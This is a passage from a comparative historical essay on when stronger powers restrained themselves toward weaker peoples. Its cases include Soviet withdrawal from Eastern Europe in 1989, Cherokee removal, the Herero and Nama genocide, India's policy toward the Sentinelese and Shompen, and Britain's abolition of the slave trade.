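Political scientists have argued for decades over why Soviet policy changed. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, stress economic decline. Soviet growth halved between 1975 and 1980. In the decade before Gorbachev took office, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one, according to CIA estimates that probably overstated Soviet performance. Brooks and Wohlforth note that Britain changed its foreign policy before 1914 when it was falling behind Germany by only 0.8 points a year. The Soviet Union also started out poorer than its main rival, with output that had never exceeded 57 percent of America's.

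Brooks and Wohlforth argue that decline made it likely that any Soviet leader would cut foreign commitments. Conservatives disliked particular concessions but had no general alternative. Yegor Ligachev, a leading conservative, agreed that the economy could not sustain a military budget of 18 percent of national income. Brooks and Wohlforth accept that Gorbachev and his advisers had ideals of their own, but argue that sceptics came to accept these ideas largely because the economy was failing.

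Robert English disagrees. He argues in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* that decline was necessary for the Soviet reforms but not sufficient. He says most of the old leadership would have been content to muddle through indefinitely. He gives more weight to the "new thinkers" around Gorbachev, who wanted their country to join the wider world rather than compete with it.

The two explanations predict different things.

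| Question | If economic decline was decisive | If new beliefs were decisive | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| When would policy change? | Gradually, as costs rose from the late 1970s | Soon after the new thinkers took power | Moscow refused to invade Poland in 1981, but gave up the Brezhnev Doctrine only in 1988–89 |
| What would another leader have done? | Cut commitments too, perhaps more slowly | Used force, or let allies use it | Unknown, though Brezhnev's Politburo ruled out invading Poland and wanted martial law |
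| Would Moscow let East German forces shoot? | Probably, unless it feared losing Western trade and loans | No | It told them not to |

Neither settled beliefs nor economic decline fully explains the timing. If Gorbachev had arrived with settled beliefs against force, he would hardly have defended the invasion of Czechoslovakia two years later. English maintains that he had intended radical change all along, but the private transcripts that Kramer found are evidence against this, at least for Eastern Europe. The economy had been declining for about a decade before the policy changed. It seems most likely that the failure of his early reforms changed Gorbachev's beliefs, and that he then acted on the new ones.

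Soviet decline explains why Moscow wanted to spend less on its empire and did not want to invade anyone. It explains less well why Gorbachev opposed a crackdown by East German forces, which would have saved an ally without a Soviet invasion. A massacre might have lost him Western trade and arms agreements, so economic motives may have mattered here too. But a leader with only economic motives might still have let Honecker try. Adam Ulam, a historian of the Soviet Union, had suggested another reason in 1975, when he predicted that if a Soviet leader ever did away with Stalin's legacy at home, the East Europeans' claims to independence would become impossible to resist.

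Craig (2012), in *The end of the cold war and soviet collapse*, argues that any adequate explanation must make nuclear weapons central. Brooks and Wohlforth allow that the weapons gave Soviet leaders a margin of safety that made withdrawal easier to accept. A country that can destroy any invader has less need for obedient neighbours as a buffer. But the Soviet Union already had a large nuclear arsenal when it invaded Czechoslovakia, so the weapons alone cannot explain why it did not use force in 1989.

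### How much depended on Gorbachev

Kramer thinks it inconceivable that any of Gorbachev's three main rivals for the leadership in 1985 would have let the bloc go. But one of them, Viktor Grishin, had told the Politburo in December 1981 that there could be "no talk at all of introducing troops" into Poland. Under Grishin, the Soviet Union might therefore not have invaded anyone in 1989, but it would probably have backed Honecker and might never have allowed the Polish election.

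Gorbachev knew that his colleagues could remove him, as Nikita Khrushchev's had removed him in 1964. By getting the Politburo to rule out force in advance, he made its members share responsibility and left them little justification for turning on him later. He also replaced the commander of the Warsaw Pact and other senior officers who had opposed the troop cuts. These precautions worked as long as he remained politically strong, but no court or elected body backed the policy.

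Gorbachev did not fully control the army. On 9 April 1989, soldiers broke up a demonstration in Tbilisi, the capital of Soviet Georgia, killing 19 people and wounding nearly 300. Kramer finds that local officials ordered the operation without Gorbachev's approval and against his stated wishes.

Gorbachev was responsible for the army's violence in Baku, the capital of Soviet Azerbaijan. In January 1990, after mobs there had murdered dozens of Armenians, he declared a state of emergency and troops stormed the city, killing more than 130 people. The killing of Armenians had largely stopped by then, and Dmitry Yazov, the Soviet defence minister, later said the aim was to keep the nationalist opposition from taking power. In January 1991 Soviet forces seized the television tower in Vilnius, the capital of Lithuania, which had declared independence the year before. Fourteen civilians died. Gorbachev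 denied giving the order, and historians still dispute how much he knew. After protests in Moscow and abroad, he did not continue the attack.

Gorbachev's objection to force was therefore much weaker inside the Soviet Union's borders than outside them. France had made a similar distinction when it let Tunisia go but fought to keep Algeria, which was legally part of France. Gorbachev may have believed that foreign countries had a right to choose their own course and Soviet republics did not, or he may have valued the republics more.

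In August 1991 a group of senior officials held Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow. Among them were Yazov, who had signed the memorandum of March 1989, and Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB chief who had carried Gorbachev's good wishes to Mazowiecki. Both had gone along with the loss of Eastern Europe, but they rebelled when a new treaty threatened to break up the Soviet Union. By then commanders shared Gorbachev's reluctance to shed blood, and they were unwilling to storm the Russian parliament building through a crowd of civilians. The coup collapsed within three days, after three protesters had died.

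By the time of the August 1991 coup, Soviet troops had left Hungary and Czechoslovakia, and Germany was reunified and in NATO. If the plotters had seized power two years earlier, they would have taken command of 380,000 troops in East Germany while Honecker was still waiting for permission to crack down.

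## Peoples with no means to resist or bargain

In 1989 Poles and East Germans could fill the streets, and Western governments controlled trade and loans that Moscow wanted. Some weaker peoples have had almost no leverage of either kind. The Cherokees of the American South in the 1830s, the Herero and Nama of south-western Africa in the 1900s, and the Sentinelese, who live today by hunting and gathering on an island in the Bay of Bengal, all faced a state they could not stop, with no powerful ally and no say in its government. The United States expelled the Cherokees. Germany's war and prison camps killed most of the Herero and about half of the Nama. India forbids anyone to land on the Sentinelese's island.

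### Cherokee removal

The Cherokees once had some leverage. They fought on the British side in the American Revolution, and afterwards the new United States needed peace with them, so it guaranteed the land they had not given up in the Treaty of Holston (1791). In *Worcester v. Georgia*, as printed by Teaching American History, Chief Justice John Marshall later suggested that the Americans had been "at least as anxious" for peace as the Cherokees. By 1830 the United States had grown from about four million people to almost thirteen million, while the Cherokees numbered only about 20,000. Cotton had made their land valuable, and nobody could force the government to keep a promise it had made when it was weaker. This was Fearon's commitment problem, which can lead the side losing power to fight early, but the Cherokees were too few for an early war to be worth trying.

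The federal government had also made a conflicting promise in 1802, when it agreed to end Indian land titles in Georgia. Presidents Thomas Jefferson, James Monroe and John Quincy Adams pressed the southern tribes to move beyond the Mississippi River but did not force them, and most refused. The Cherokees adopted a written constitution in 1827 and founded a newspaper the next year, partly to meet white Americans' demands that they become "civilized". Georgia's legislature responded by dividing Cherokee territory among the state's counties and declaring Cherokee laws void from June 1830.

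President Andrew Jackson, who took office in 1829, sided with Georgia and asked Congress for authority to negotiate exchanges of land. Jenkins and Gray (2023), in *Congress and the Political Economy of the Indian Removal Act*, follow the bill through Congress. The Senate passed it by 28 votes to 19. Jackson's supporters held 64 percent of the seats in the House of Representatives, but large numbers of petitions against removal arrived from the North, many organized by women, who, like the tribes, could not vote. Joseph Hemphill, a Pennsylvania member of Jackson's own party, proposed sending three neutral commissioners to ask the tribes whether they wanted to move, which would have delayed the bill by up to a year. The Speaker of the House broke three tied votes to keep the bill moving, and the House passed it on 26 May 1830 by 102 to 97.

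The Constitution gave slave states extra seats in the House by counting three-fifths of their enslaved people, who could not vote. The historian Garry Wills has argued that the bill would have failed without those seats.

Some white voters did punish House members for backing removal. Jenkins and Gray compared how members did in the elections of 1828 and 1830, allowing for party, earlier vote share and how far each member's voting record departed from what his district would predict. Members from districts where Jackson was weak lost a significant share of the vote if they had backed removal. When Jenkins and Gray ran the same test on all 185 recorded House votes before the election, the four that best explained members' election results were all about removal. Their method mainly detects issues that divided Jackson's supporters from his opponents, so it could miss others.

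The penalty came too late to help the Cherokees, because the bill was already law. It also fell mainly where Jackson was already unpopular. Davy Crockett, who represented a Tennessee district, said that his vote against removal would "not make me ashamed in the Day of Judgment", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Indian Removal Act*. He lost his seat in 1831. Resistance in the Senate also faded. Senators approved a removal treaty with the Creeks 43 to 0 in 1832, and two with the Seminoles 33 to 0 in 1834.

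### The missionaries' case and the land lottery

The Cherokees also sued Georgia, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1831 that it had no jurisdiction. A second case began when two white missionaries, Samuel Worcester and Elizur Butler, refused to obtain the licence that Georgia required of white people living on Cherokee land. A Georgia court sentenced them to four years' hard labour, and the Cherokee Nation hired lawyers for their appeal. In March 1832 the Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* that the Cherokees were a distinct nation with a right to their territory, and that Georgia's laws had no force there.

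Georgia ignored the ruling and kept the missionaries in prison. According to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Worcester v. Georgia*, Jackson told a friend that the decision "fell still born" and that the court could not make Georgia obey. He was right, since the court had no troops and depended on the president to act. He probably never said "John Marshall has made his decision; now let him enforce it".

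The missionaries had sympathizers across the country, and criticism of their imprisonment embarrassed Georgia. Jackson's allies also wanted to avoid a quarrel with the state while South Carolina was threatening to defy federal tariffs. Georgia repealed the licence law, the two men accepted a pardon, and they left prison in January 1833. Public pressure had freed the two white missionaries, but the Cherokees remained subject to Georgia's other laws.

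By then Georgia was giving the land away. In November 1832 the Cherokees' newspaper reported that Governor Wilson Lumpkin was distributing "the lands and gold mines of the Cherokee nation" by lottery (article reproduced in the Murray County Museum's *Land Lottery Winners, 1832*). Lumpkin had led the argument for removal in the House two years earlier. *Shocking Behavior* (Bleakley and Ferrie, 2013) uses the lottery to study how sudden wealth affects families, and its figures show how many Georgians had a stake in removal. Entry cost 12.5 cents and was open to almost every white man who had lived in the state for three years. More than 97 percent of those eligible took part, and about 15,000 won. A typical prize was 160 acres, worth perhaps $700 by 1850, or more than 900 days' pay for an unskilled labourer.

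Cherokees were still living on these plots when the winners received their claims. Nearly every white man in the state had just entered a lottery whose prizes depended on the Cherokees' removal, and a politician who defended the treaties would have been telling thousands of voters to give back a prize worth close to the median wealth of the time.

The Cherokees lost their legal claim to their eastern land through a treaty that most of them rejected. In December 1835 an American commissioner met 300 to 500 Cherokees at New Echota, their capital. The principal chief, John Ross, had urged his people to stay away, so supporters of removal dominated the meeting. They signed away all the eastern land for $5 million and territory in what is now Oklahoma. Ross's side sent Congress protest lists with some 13,000 names. The Senate ratified the treaty in May 1836 by 31 votes to 15, and a single changed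 vote would have denied it the two-thirds it needed.

Soldiers began taking Cherokees from their homes in May 1838 and held most of them in camps for the summer. Nobody kept a full count of the deaths, and estimates differ. The National Endowment for the Humanities' *Trails of Tears, Plural* puts deaths in the camps at about 2,000, with 2,000 to 3,000 more on the journey and soon after. Butler, the missionary who had gone to prison in Georgia, travelled west with them as a doctor and estimated more than 4,000 deaths, according to the National Park Service's *What Happened on the Trail of Tears*. *The Price of Cherokee Removal* (Gregg and Wishart, 2012) puts deaths considerably below 4,000.

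Gregg and Wishart also calculate that American taxpayers bore about 44 percent of the total cost of removal. Removal was expensive for the country as a whole, but Georgians received the land while taxpayers everywhere shared the bill. The historian Claudio Saunt thinks a few more years of delay might have let the southern tribes keep their homes, because the financial panic of 1837 and then the dispute over slavery would have slowed the campaign. Jenkins and Gray consider this very unlikely because it would have required several improbable events in a row.

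Even in the South, removal was incomplete. About 1,000 Cherokees in the mountains of North Carolina and Tennessee escaped the roundup, and a few hundred Seminoles remained in Florida after a war that lasted until 1842. Both groups held out in places that few white farmers wanted.

### Von Trotha's order

German South West Africa, now Namibia, had fewer than 5,000 white residents in 1904. The Herero, who herded cattle in the centre of the colony, had been losing land and animals to settlers and traders. On 12 January they rebelled under their chief, Samuel Maharero, and killed more than a hundred settlers and soldiers. Maharero had told his men to spare women, children and missionaries.

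The governor, Theodor Leutwein, wanted to defeat the Herero and then negotiate. In February he wrote to Berlin that he disagreed with people who wanted to destroy the Herero altogether. He doubted it was possible, and he thought it would be a serious economic mistake because the colony needed them as cattle breeders and labourers. His letter is a clear example of an encompassing interest. Under his approach, the Herero would survive as a workforce, with no promise that they would keep their land or freedom.

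Kaiser Wilhelm II gave the command to Lieutenant General Lothar von Trotha, who had fought in earlier colonial wars and did not want to negotiate. On 11 August 1904 Trotha's troops attacked the Herero at the Waterberg, a plateau where thousands of families had gathered with their cattle. Most of the Herero broke through the German lines and fled into the Omaheke, a dry region to the east. The troops pursued them and occupied the waterholes. They shot many they caught, but far more died of thirst.

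On 2 October von Trotha announced that his troops would shoot every Herero man found inside the colony, "with or without a gun, with or without cattle". He said he would drive women and children back to their people or have them shot at. In a separate instruction he told soldiers to fire over the heads of women and children to make them run. This made little practical difference, since they could run only into the desert. The historian Isabel Hull argues that the mass killing, which no one in Berlin had planned, started during the pursuit, before the order, and grew out of the German army's habit of seeking total victory.

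Von Trotha's report took weeks to reach Berlin. Alfred von Schlieffen, the chief of the general staff, sympathized with von Trotha's aim but doubted that he had the means to achieve it. Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow asked Kaiser Wilhelm II to cancel the order, arguing that it was contrary to Christian and humane principles, could not be carried out, would ruin the colony by removing its workers, and would damage Germany's reputation abroad. Bülow was writing privately, which makes his moral argument more credible, but he had reason to include anything that might persuade Wilhelm. At first Wilhelm wanted only to offer mercy to Herero who surrendered. Bülow insisted on a clear reversal, and Wilhelm agreed in early December, more than two months after the order.

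The second galley reached Mitylene in time to prevent the massacre Athens had ordered. In South West Africa, most of the killing was over before Berlin's countermand arrived, and even the new policy was to put survivors in camps.

### The camps and the count of the dead

The army collected the Herero who surrendered, mostly starving women and children, and made them build railways, unload ships and work for private firms. The Nama, herders in the south, had helped the Germans fight the Herero. They rebelled in October 1904, and the army imprisoned many of them too. The worst camp was on Shark Island, a cold and windy rock off the port of Lüderitz. By the army's own count, 7,682 of about 17,000 prisoners in the colony, or 45 percent, died between October 1904 and March 1907.

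In April 1907 one officer, the new commander Ludwig von Estorff, stopped some of it by moving the Nama off Shark Island. He had promised them decent treatment when they surrendered, and he told Berlin that he would not assign his officers to work fit for a hangman. A colonial official had wanted to keep the Nama on the island for security. Estorff's protest is stronger evidence of moral belief than Bülow's, because he gave up something his superiors valued and took responsibility for doing so.

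Most estimates put the dead at 40,000 to 80,000 Herero and around 10,000 Nama. The range is wide mainly because nobody had counted the Herero before the war. A 1911 census found about 15,000 Herero and just under 10,000 Nama.

German democracy helped the Herero and Nama even less than American democracy had helped the Cherokees. Social Democrats in the Reichstag, the elected parliament, denounced the war. In December 1906 a majority of the Reichstag refused to pay for more troops, so Bülow dissolved it and campaigned on the colonial issue. His allies won, and the Social Democrats fell from 81 seats to 43. The government meanwhile confiscated almost all Herero and Nama land and made Africans carry passes. By 1913 the colony had nearly 15,000 white residents, who complained of the shortage of workers that Leutwein had predicted.

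The German government recognized the killings as genocide in 2021 and offered Namibia €1.1 billion over thirty years, but many Herero and Nama leaders rejected the terms. DW's *A century after Namibia genocide, Germany is still struggling* (2026) reports that opposition parties forced a debate in the German parliament in October 2026. Namibian Sun's *Genocide deal enters ‘final stretch’* (2026) quotes the Namibian government as saying in December that the talks were in their final technical and legal phase.

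### The Sentinelese

North Sentinel Island is about the size of Manhattan and lies some 64 kilometres west of Port Blair, the capital of India's Andaman and Nicobar Islands. *Inside North Sentinel Island* (Dole, 2026) describes the islanders as hunter-gatherers who have consistently rejected contact. Estimates of their population usually fall between 50 and 200. They have no immunity to many common diseases.

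Contact with outsiders nearly wiped out the Great Andamanese, who were neighbours of the Sentinelese. They probably numbered at least 5,000 in 1858, when Britain founded a penal colony at Port Blair, and they were the peoples living nearest to it. Measles, syphilis, influenza and some fighting reduced them to 625 by 1901 and to 19 by 1961. In 1880 Maurice Portman, a British officer, landed on North Sentinel and carried off an elderly Sentinelese couple and four children. The couple soon fell ill and died, and he sent the children back with presents.

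India inherited the islands in 1947. A 1956 regulation let the government reserve land for the tribes and keep outsiders away, and the ban now extends five nautical miles from North Sentinel's shore. But for four decades the government itself did not leave the Sentinelese alone. The anthropologist Triloknath Pandit landed in 1967, and later expeditions left coconuts, pots and toys on the beach. The islanders often shot arrows at the visitors, hitting a film director in the thigh in 1974. On 4 January 1991 they came into the water unarmed and took coconuts from the visitors' hands.

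The Indian government stopped the visits in the mid-1990s, just after they had begun to succeed. Officials could see what contact had done to the Great Andamanese, and they had no clear reason to pursue a friendship that might kill the islanders. A change in officials' beliefs seems to be the best explanation, since neither the island's value nor India's power over it had changed.

India kept the policy even after the Sentinelese killed outsiders. In 2006 they killed two fishermen whose boat had drifted ashore, and India prosecuted nobody. In November 2018 they killed John Chau, an American missionary who had paid local fishermen to take him to the island illegally. Police arrested the people who had helped him and opened a murder case against unknown persons, but did not land. They abandoned the attempt to recover his body after anthropologists warned that it would endanger both sides. An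 American official later said that the US government had not asked India to punish the islanders.

Britain had responded very differently to similar killings a century and a half earlier. In 1867, after sailors from a British ship disappeared on Little Andaman, another island in the group, a landing party shot many of the inhabitants. Five of its members received the Victoria Cross, Britain's highest award for bravery, for rescuing their comrades from the surf.

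India observes the ban itself but doesn't always stop others from breaking it. In March 2025 another American, Mykhailo Polyakov, reached the beach by motorized inflatable boat, stayed for a few minutes and left behind a coconut and a can of Diet Coke. Police arrested him two days later. Chau and Polyakov both got past the patrols, and either could have spread an infection before the authorities knew he had landed.

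India gives up little by leaving the island alone. The main expense is patrolling, but the navy and coast guard would watch these waters anyway because major shipping routes pass nearby. India also forgoes some fishing, timber and tourism, but coral reefs make landing difficult, the island has no good harbour, and the archipelago has hundreds of other islands. The policy is only slight restraint by the strict definition, because India would gain so little by taking the island. India's refusal to avenge the killings is better evidence of restraint, since governments have often thought that their authority required revenge.

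### The Shompen and the port on Great Nicobar

Great Nicobar, at the southern end of the same territory, is fifteen times as large as North Sentinel and lies near the entrance to the Strait of Malacca, one of the world's busiest shipping routes. A few hundred Shompen live in its forests, mostly by hunting, gathering and small-scale gardening, and many of them avoid outsiders. The Nicobarese, who are more numerous, lived along the coast until the 2004 tsunami drove them into government settlements.

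The Indian government is spending $9 billion on a container port, an airport and a city on Great Nicobar, according to *It's one of the world's most isolated islands. Here come the bulldozers* (Khandekar and Nair, 2026). The island has about 8,000 inhabitants, and the plans allow for more than 300,000 over thirty years. About half of the project's 166 square kilometres lies in a tribal reserve under the 1956 regulation. The government says it will not displace the Shompen and will add other land to the reserve. In 2022 the Nicobarese council withdrew its consent, saying officials had rushed it. Very few outsiders speak the Shompen's languages, so nobody can be sure what the Shompen understand of the plan.

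In 2024, 39 genocide scholars warned India's president that the project would be a death sentence for the Shompen. That fear is reasonable because newcomers could bring disease, though the outcome depends on how well officials keep them away from the Shompen. India has no record of doing this beside a large city.

The Jarawa, another people of the Andamans, show what may happen in between. The government built a highway through their forest in the 1970s and 1980s. After the Jarawa stopped attacking outsiders in the late 1990s, measles broke out among them and tourists began driving through to look at them. The Supreme Court ordered the road closed inside the reserve in 2002, but the local administration kept it open because settlers farther north depended on it. The Jarawa have survived and grown to several hundred people. Like Georgia, the administration disregarded a court when obeying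 would have been against its interests, but it did not drive the tribe out.

### Why some peoples were protected

| | Cherokees, 1830s | Herero and Nama, 1904–08 | Sentinelese, since the 1990s | Shompen, 2020s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the land to outsiders | High, for cotton and gold | Moderate, for grazing | Very low | High, for a port |
| Settler demand | Almost every white man in Georgia entered the lottery | A few thousand settlers wanted land and workers | None | The state plans to bring settlers in |
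| Who decided | Georgia, Congress and the president | The Kaiser and a general in the field | New Delhi and Port Blair | New Delhi |
| Outside scrutiny | Heavy | Little until after the worst killing | Heavy | Heavy |
| Result | Expulsion | Mass killing and forced labour | Left alone | Construction planned inside their reserve |

Replacement value, an idea that also appears in arguments about how AI systems might treat people, fits this comparison better than any other single condition. The fit is most convincing in the Andaman and Nicobar Islands, where one government applies one law to three vulnerable peoples. India protects the Sentinelese almost completely, but it has compromised the Jarawa's reserve for a road and opened part of the Shompen's reserve for a port. The three peoples differ in other ways, and the Sentinelese refuse contact unusually clearly by shooting arrows at visitors,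 but they could not stop the Indian navy if the government wanted a harbour on North Sentinel.

Von Trotha's killing of the Herero probably came from his belief in racial war and from an army that treated anything short of annihilation as failure. The value of the land does not explain it, because Germany could have taken the Herero's pastures and kept them alive as workers, as Leutwein advised and many settlers wanted. Killing them destroyed much of what made the colony profitable. Replacement value can explain why a strong power drives people off their land, but a power that kills people it could have exploited must have some other motive.

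Politicians could win votes by supporting the seizure of Cherokee land because white settlers wanted it. White Georgians could elect a governor and members of Congress, while the Cherokees could elect neither. French settlers in Algeria similarly had far more political influence than the Muslim majority. No comparable group of voters wants North Sentinel. But von Trotha's campaign shows that a catastrophe can happen without settlers driving it, and on Great Nicobar the national government is itself creating the demand for land.

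A distant ruler may have less to gain from a people's land, but also less reason to want its inhabitants alive. Most petitions against Cherokee removal came from northern districts whose people had no claim on the land, which helped them judge the policy on its merits. In South West Africa, Governor Leutwein was milder than the general sent from Germany because he would have to run the colony afterwards and needed its people.

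Outside scrutiny was heaviest in the Cherokee case, which involved petitions, newspapers, a Supreme Court victory and two imprisoned missionaries, but it did not prevent their removal. Scrutiny helped Bülow argue against the extermination order, but he still approved the camps, which attracted less attention. Scrutiny from campaigners probably helps keep visitors off North Sentinel, where the law is easy to obey, but the same campaigners have so far been unable to stop the port on Great Nicobar.

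A stronger power's restraint depends on its beliefs as well as on the value of the land. North Sentinel was worth about as little to Britain in 1880 as it is to India now, yet the British officer Portman kidnapped its people and India stays away. Better knowledge of disease and the modern view that an isolated people may refuse contact each explain part of the difference. That view has prevailed where the land has almost no value to outsiders. On Great Nicobar it conflicts with a $9 billion project, and the government has promised to protect the Shompen while it builds.

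## Which conditions the cases support

On India's islands, how well the government protected each people depended largely on the value of the land. More broadly, strong powers in the other cases also usually held back where harsher action would have gained them little on balance. The clearest exception is Britain's decision in 1807 to give up its slave trade.

The first seven cases in the table involved at least some restraint, and the other eight involved little or none. "Likely gain" means the net benefit the stronger side could expect from the harsher course. The table omits the American atomic offer of 1946 because the United States gave nothing up.

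| Case | Could have done worse | Likely gain | Leverage of the weaker side | Third-party pressure | Domestic bodies able to stop harm | Decision-makers' beliefs | Did restraint last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Partly | Doubtful | Army facing Western Europe | Britain controlled air bases | President | Against starting a war | Yes |
| US in Germany and Japan, 1945–52 | Yes | Small | Little | Soviet rivalry | President, Congress | A harsh peace breeds war | Mostly, but not on Okinawa |
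| US and NATO allies, since 1949 | Yes | Small | Bases, troops, trade | Soviet rivalry until 1991 | Congress | Allies are worth keeping | Mostly, despite threats over Greenland |
| Britain in India, 1947 | Doubtful | Small | Mass movement, unreliable army | Limited | Cabinet, Parliament | For eventual self-rule | Yes |
| Soviet Union in Eastern Europe, 1989 | Yes | Doubtful | Mass protest | Western trade and loans | Politburo | Against force abroad | Yes, but not inside Soviet borders |
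| India and the Sentinelese, since the 1990s | Yes | Very small | None | Campaigners | Government, courts | Contact kills | Yes, so far |
| Britain and the slave trade, from 1807 | Yes | Large | Almost none | Little | Parliament | Slavery is a national sin | Yes |
| US and the Cherokees, 1830s | Yes | Large | Almost none | None | Congress, Supreme Court | Divided | No |
| Germany and the Herero and Nama, 1904–08 | Yes | Negative | Their labour | Little | Kaiser, Reichstag | Racial war | No |
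| Soviet Union in eastern Germany, 1945–53 | Yes | Large at first | Flight to the West | Little | None | Reparations were due | Demands eased from 1954 |
| US in Iran and Guatemala, 1953–54 | Yes | Moderate | Almost none | Weak | None that knew in time | Fear of communism | No |
| Netherlands in Indonesia, 1945–49 | At first | Large, ministers thought | Guerrilla war | Strong | Parliament | The Republic was illegitimate | No |
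| France in Algeria, 1954–62 | Yes | Large for settlers | Guerrilla war | Limited | Parliament | Algeria was France | Not until 1962 |
| Soviet Union in Czechoslovakia, 1968 | Yes | Large, leaders thought | Little | Little | Politburo | Duty to defend communist rule | No |
| India and the Shompen, 2020s | Yes | Large | None | Campaigners | Government, courts | A port and protection can coexist | Weakening |

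Capability explains little of the difference between the cases, since nearly all these powers had it. The United States during its nuclear monopoly and Britain in India had the least, so those two cases deserve less weight as examples of restraint.

### What the stronger side stood to gain

The Cherokees and the Sentinelese both faced governments they could not stop, and the biggest difference between them was how much their land was worth to outsiders. But that comparison spans 160 years and two countries, and ideas about isolated peoples changed over that time. Promises that a single government made and later had reason to break are better evidence. American treaties with the Cherokees and India's reserve for the Shompen were reliable only while the land was worth little to outsiders.

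The occupations of Germany help separate the effects of economic need from those of ideology. Democratic France planned to exploit its zone, much as the communist Soviet Union did, so economic need is a better explanation than ideology for how much each occupier took. Ideology explains more about the governments they left behind.

A low expected gain does not guarantee restraint, since von Trotha killed the Herero against Germany's own economic interest.

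### Leverage and outside pressure

The contrast between America's NATO allies and Guatemala suggests that leverage protects the weak, but it seems to matter most when the stronger side has something to gain from harming them. The Sentinelese have no leverage and have so far been safe.

Outside pressure has a mixed record. It helped push the Dutch out of Indonesia but strengthened the hard-liners in France. It probably works best when it adds to losses the stronger side is already suffering, such as those from the guerrilla war in Indonesia.

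### Settlers and vetoes

Settlers and their allies could block a French exit from Algeria, whereas no comparable group could keep Britain in India. Britain and France differed in other ways, so it helps to look at Kenya, a British colony with settlers. Britain began fighting the Mau Mau uprising there five years after leaving India. *Beyond the League Table of Barbarity* (Brocades Zaalberg and Luttikhuis, 2024) names British abuses in Kenya and French torture in Algeria as the iconic cases of colonial brutality.

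A much larger comparison supports the point about settlers. *Civilized Barbarism* (MacDonald, 2023) examines 193 cases of a state fighting a colonial war between 1816 and 2003. The state's forces targeted civilians in 76 percent of these cases, compared with 31 percent in wars between states. In a regression that held other conditions constant, the predicted chance of targeting civilians was 61 percentage points higher in colonies with many settlers than in directly ruled colonies without them. It was 46 points higher when the colonial power saw its opponents as racially different, though that result was less stable. The data cover only wars that happened, so they cannot show whether settlers make war more likely.

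Democracy does not solve this problem, because the colonized, unlike settlers, usually could not vote. In *Unprecedented Development*, Szostak credits democratic institutions with letting Europeans question their empires, and says decolonization was often reasonably peaceful as a result. That is true of some colonies, but MacDonald also counts eight colonial wars after 1945 in which a state deliberately killed at least 50,000 noncombatants.

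### What changed between 1968 and 1989

The Soviet army could have imposed its will on Eastern Europe in both 1968 and 1989, and no elected body could have stopped it in either year. Moscow also had more to lose by holding back in 1989, when Communists were losing office across the region, than in 1968, when they still governed Czechoslovakia. If the stakes had decided the matter, the Soviet Union would have used more force in 1989 than in 1968.

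By then, economic decline had also made force harder for the Soviet Union to afford, so beliefs were not the only thing that had changed. But decline better explains why the invasions ended than why Gorbachev discouraged even a local crackdown in East Germany.

Beliefs can remove restraint as well as create it. MacDonald compares Britain's war against the white Boers of South Africa, which began in 1899, with the suppression of a Zulu rebellion there in 1906. Thousands of Boer civilians died in British camps, but officials tried to improve the camps after critics in Britain protested, and the cabinet banned expanding bullets. Colonial troops fighting the Zulus carried such bullets, and nobody objected.

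### How much moral belief can pay for

In most of the restrained cases, moral belief and self-interest pointed the same way, so those cases don't show how much people will give up for a belief. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) studies a case where the two conflicted. Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807, even though British ships had carried 52 percent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805 and British colonies grew 55 percent of the world's sugar. Britain then spent sixty years trying to stop other countries' slave trading. The ban was restraint in the strict sense, but the later campaign was mostly coercion of those countries.

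Kaufmann and Pape listed the ways Britain lost money, and expressed each as a yearly average share of national income from 1808 to 1867.

| Source of loss | Percent of national income |
|---|---|
| Slave trade, including supplies to slave traders | 0.55 |
| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24 |
| Shipping of sugar | 0.23 |
| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
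| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Navy, courts and diplomacy | 0.05 |
| Published total | 1.78 |

The items add up to 1.95 percent, which differs from the stated total by the amount of the lost exports to West Africa. Those exports may overlap with the supplies to slave traders. Lost business and higher sugar prices make up nearly nine-tenths of either total, and those figures depend on how much Britain would have traded if it had kept buying slaves. The estimate is therefore rough, but even half of it would be large compared with rich countries' development aid without commercial conditions, which averaged 0.23 percent of national income from 1975 to 1996. About 5,000 British people also died in the campaign, mostly of disease.

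Some historians doubt that Britain sacrificed anything. Walvin, in *Why Did Britain Abolish the Slave Trade?*, describes a general consensus in this century that Britain acted for economic reasons, a view that goes back to Eric Williams's *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). Kaufmann and Pape reject Williams's claim that the sugar colonies were already in decline, because the colonies' share of world output was rising when Parliament acted. In newer work summarized in Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan found that ideology was the main influence on how members of Parliament voted on ending the naval patrols. The patrols took up more than 14 percent of the fleet at their peak, but they were also among the cheapest parts of the policy, so these votes don't show that members would have knowingly accepted its full cost.

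Moral disapproval was not enough to start the campaign. Most Britons thought slavery wrong by the mid-eighteenth century, yet no sizeable group demanded action before the 1780s. *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview in Asterisk, describes people who learned about the slave trade, were horrified and did nothing.

The pressure came mainly from Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, and from evangelicals within it. They feared that God would punish the country for slavery, and many Dissenters linked slave owners to the aristocrats and bishops who restricted Dissenters' rights. Kaufmann and Pape argue that this domestic quarrel, more than sympathy for Africans, made them willing to make sacrifices for abolition. In 1807 many conservatives accepted abolition because they would lose less power from it than from electoral reform.

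After the electoral reform of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21 percent of voters, while the two main parties were 4 to 16 points apart at elections from 1835 to 1857. Either party could lose power by offending them. Kaufmann and Pape call this a "saintly logroll", in which politicians accept a moral movement's costly programme to win its support. In 1841 a government fell after it tried to end the tariff advantage that sugar from British colonies had over slave-grown foreign sugar. Five years later supporters of cheaper sugar had mobilized too, and Parliament equalized the duties. Sugar production and demand for slaves then rose sharply in Brazil and Cuba.

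British institutions sometimes protected the slave traders. According to *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012), a British judge ruled in 1817 that the navy had no right to search foreign ships in peacetime, because searches would violate other European states' independence. The same article argues that British force succeeded against Brazil's slave trade in 1850 partly because the Brazilian state, which had outlawed the trade in 1831 but failed to enforce the ban, had by then become strong enough to do so.

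### Ranking the conditions

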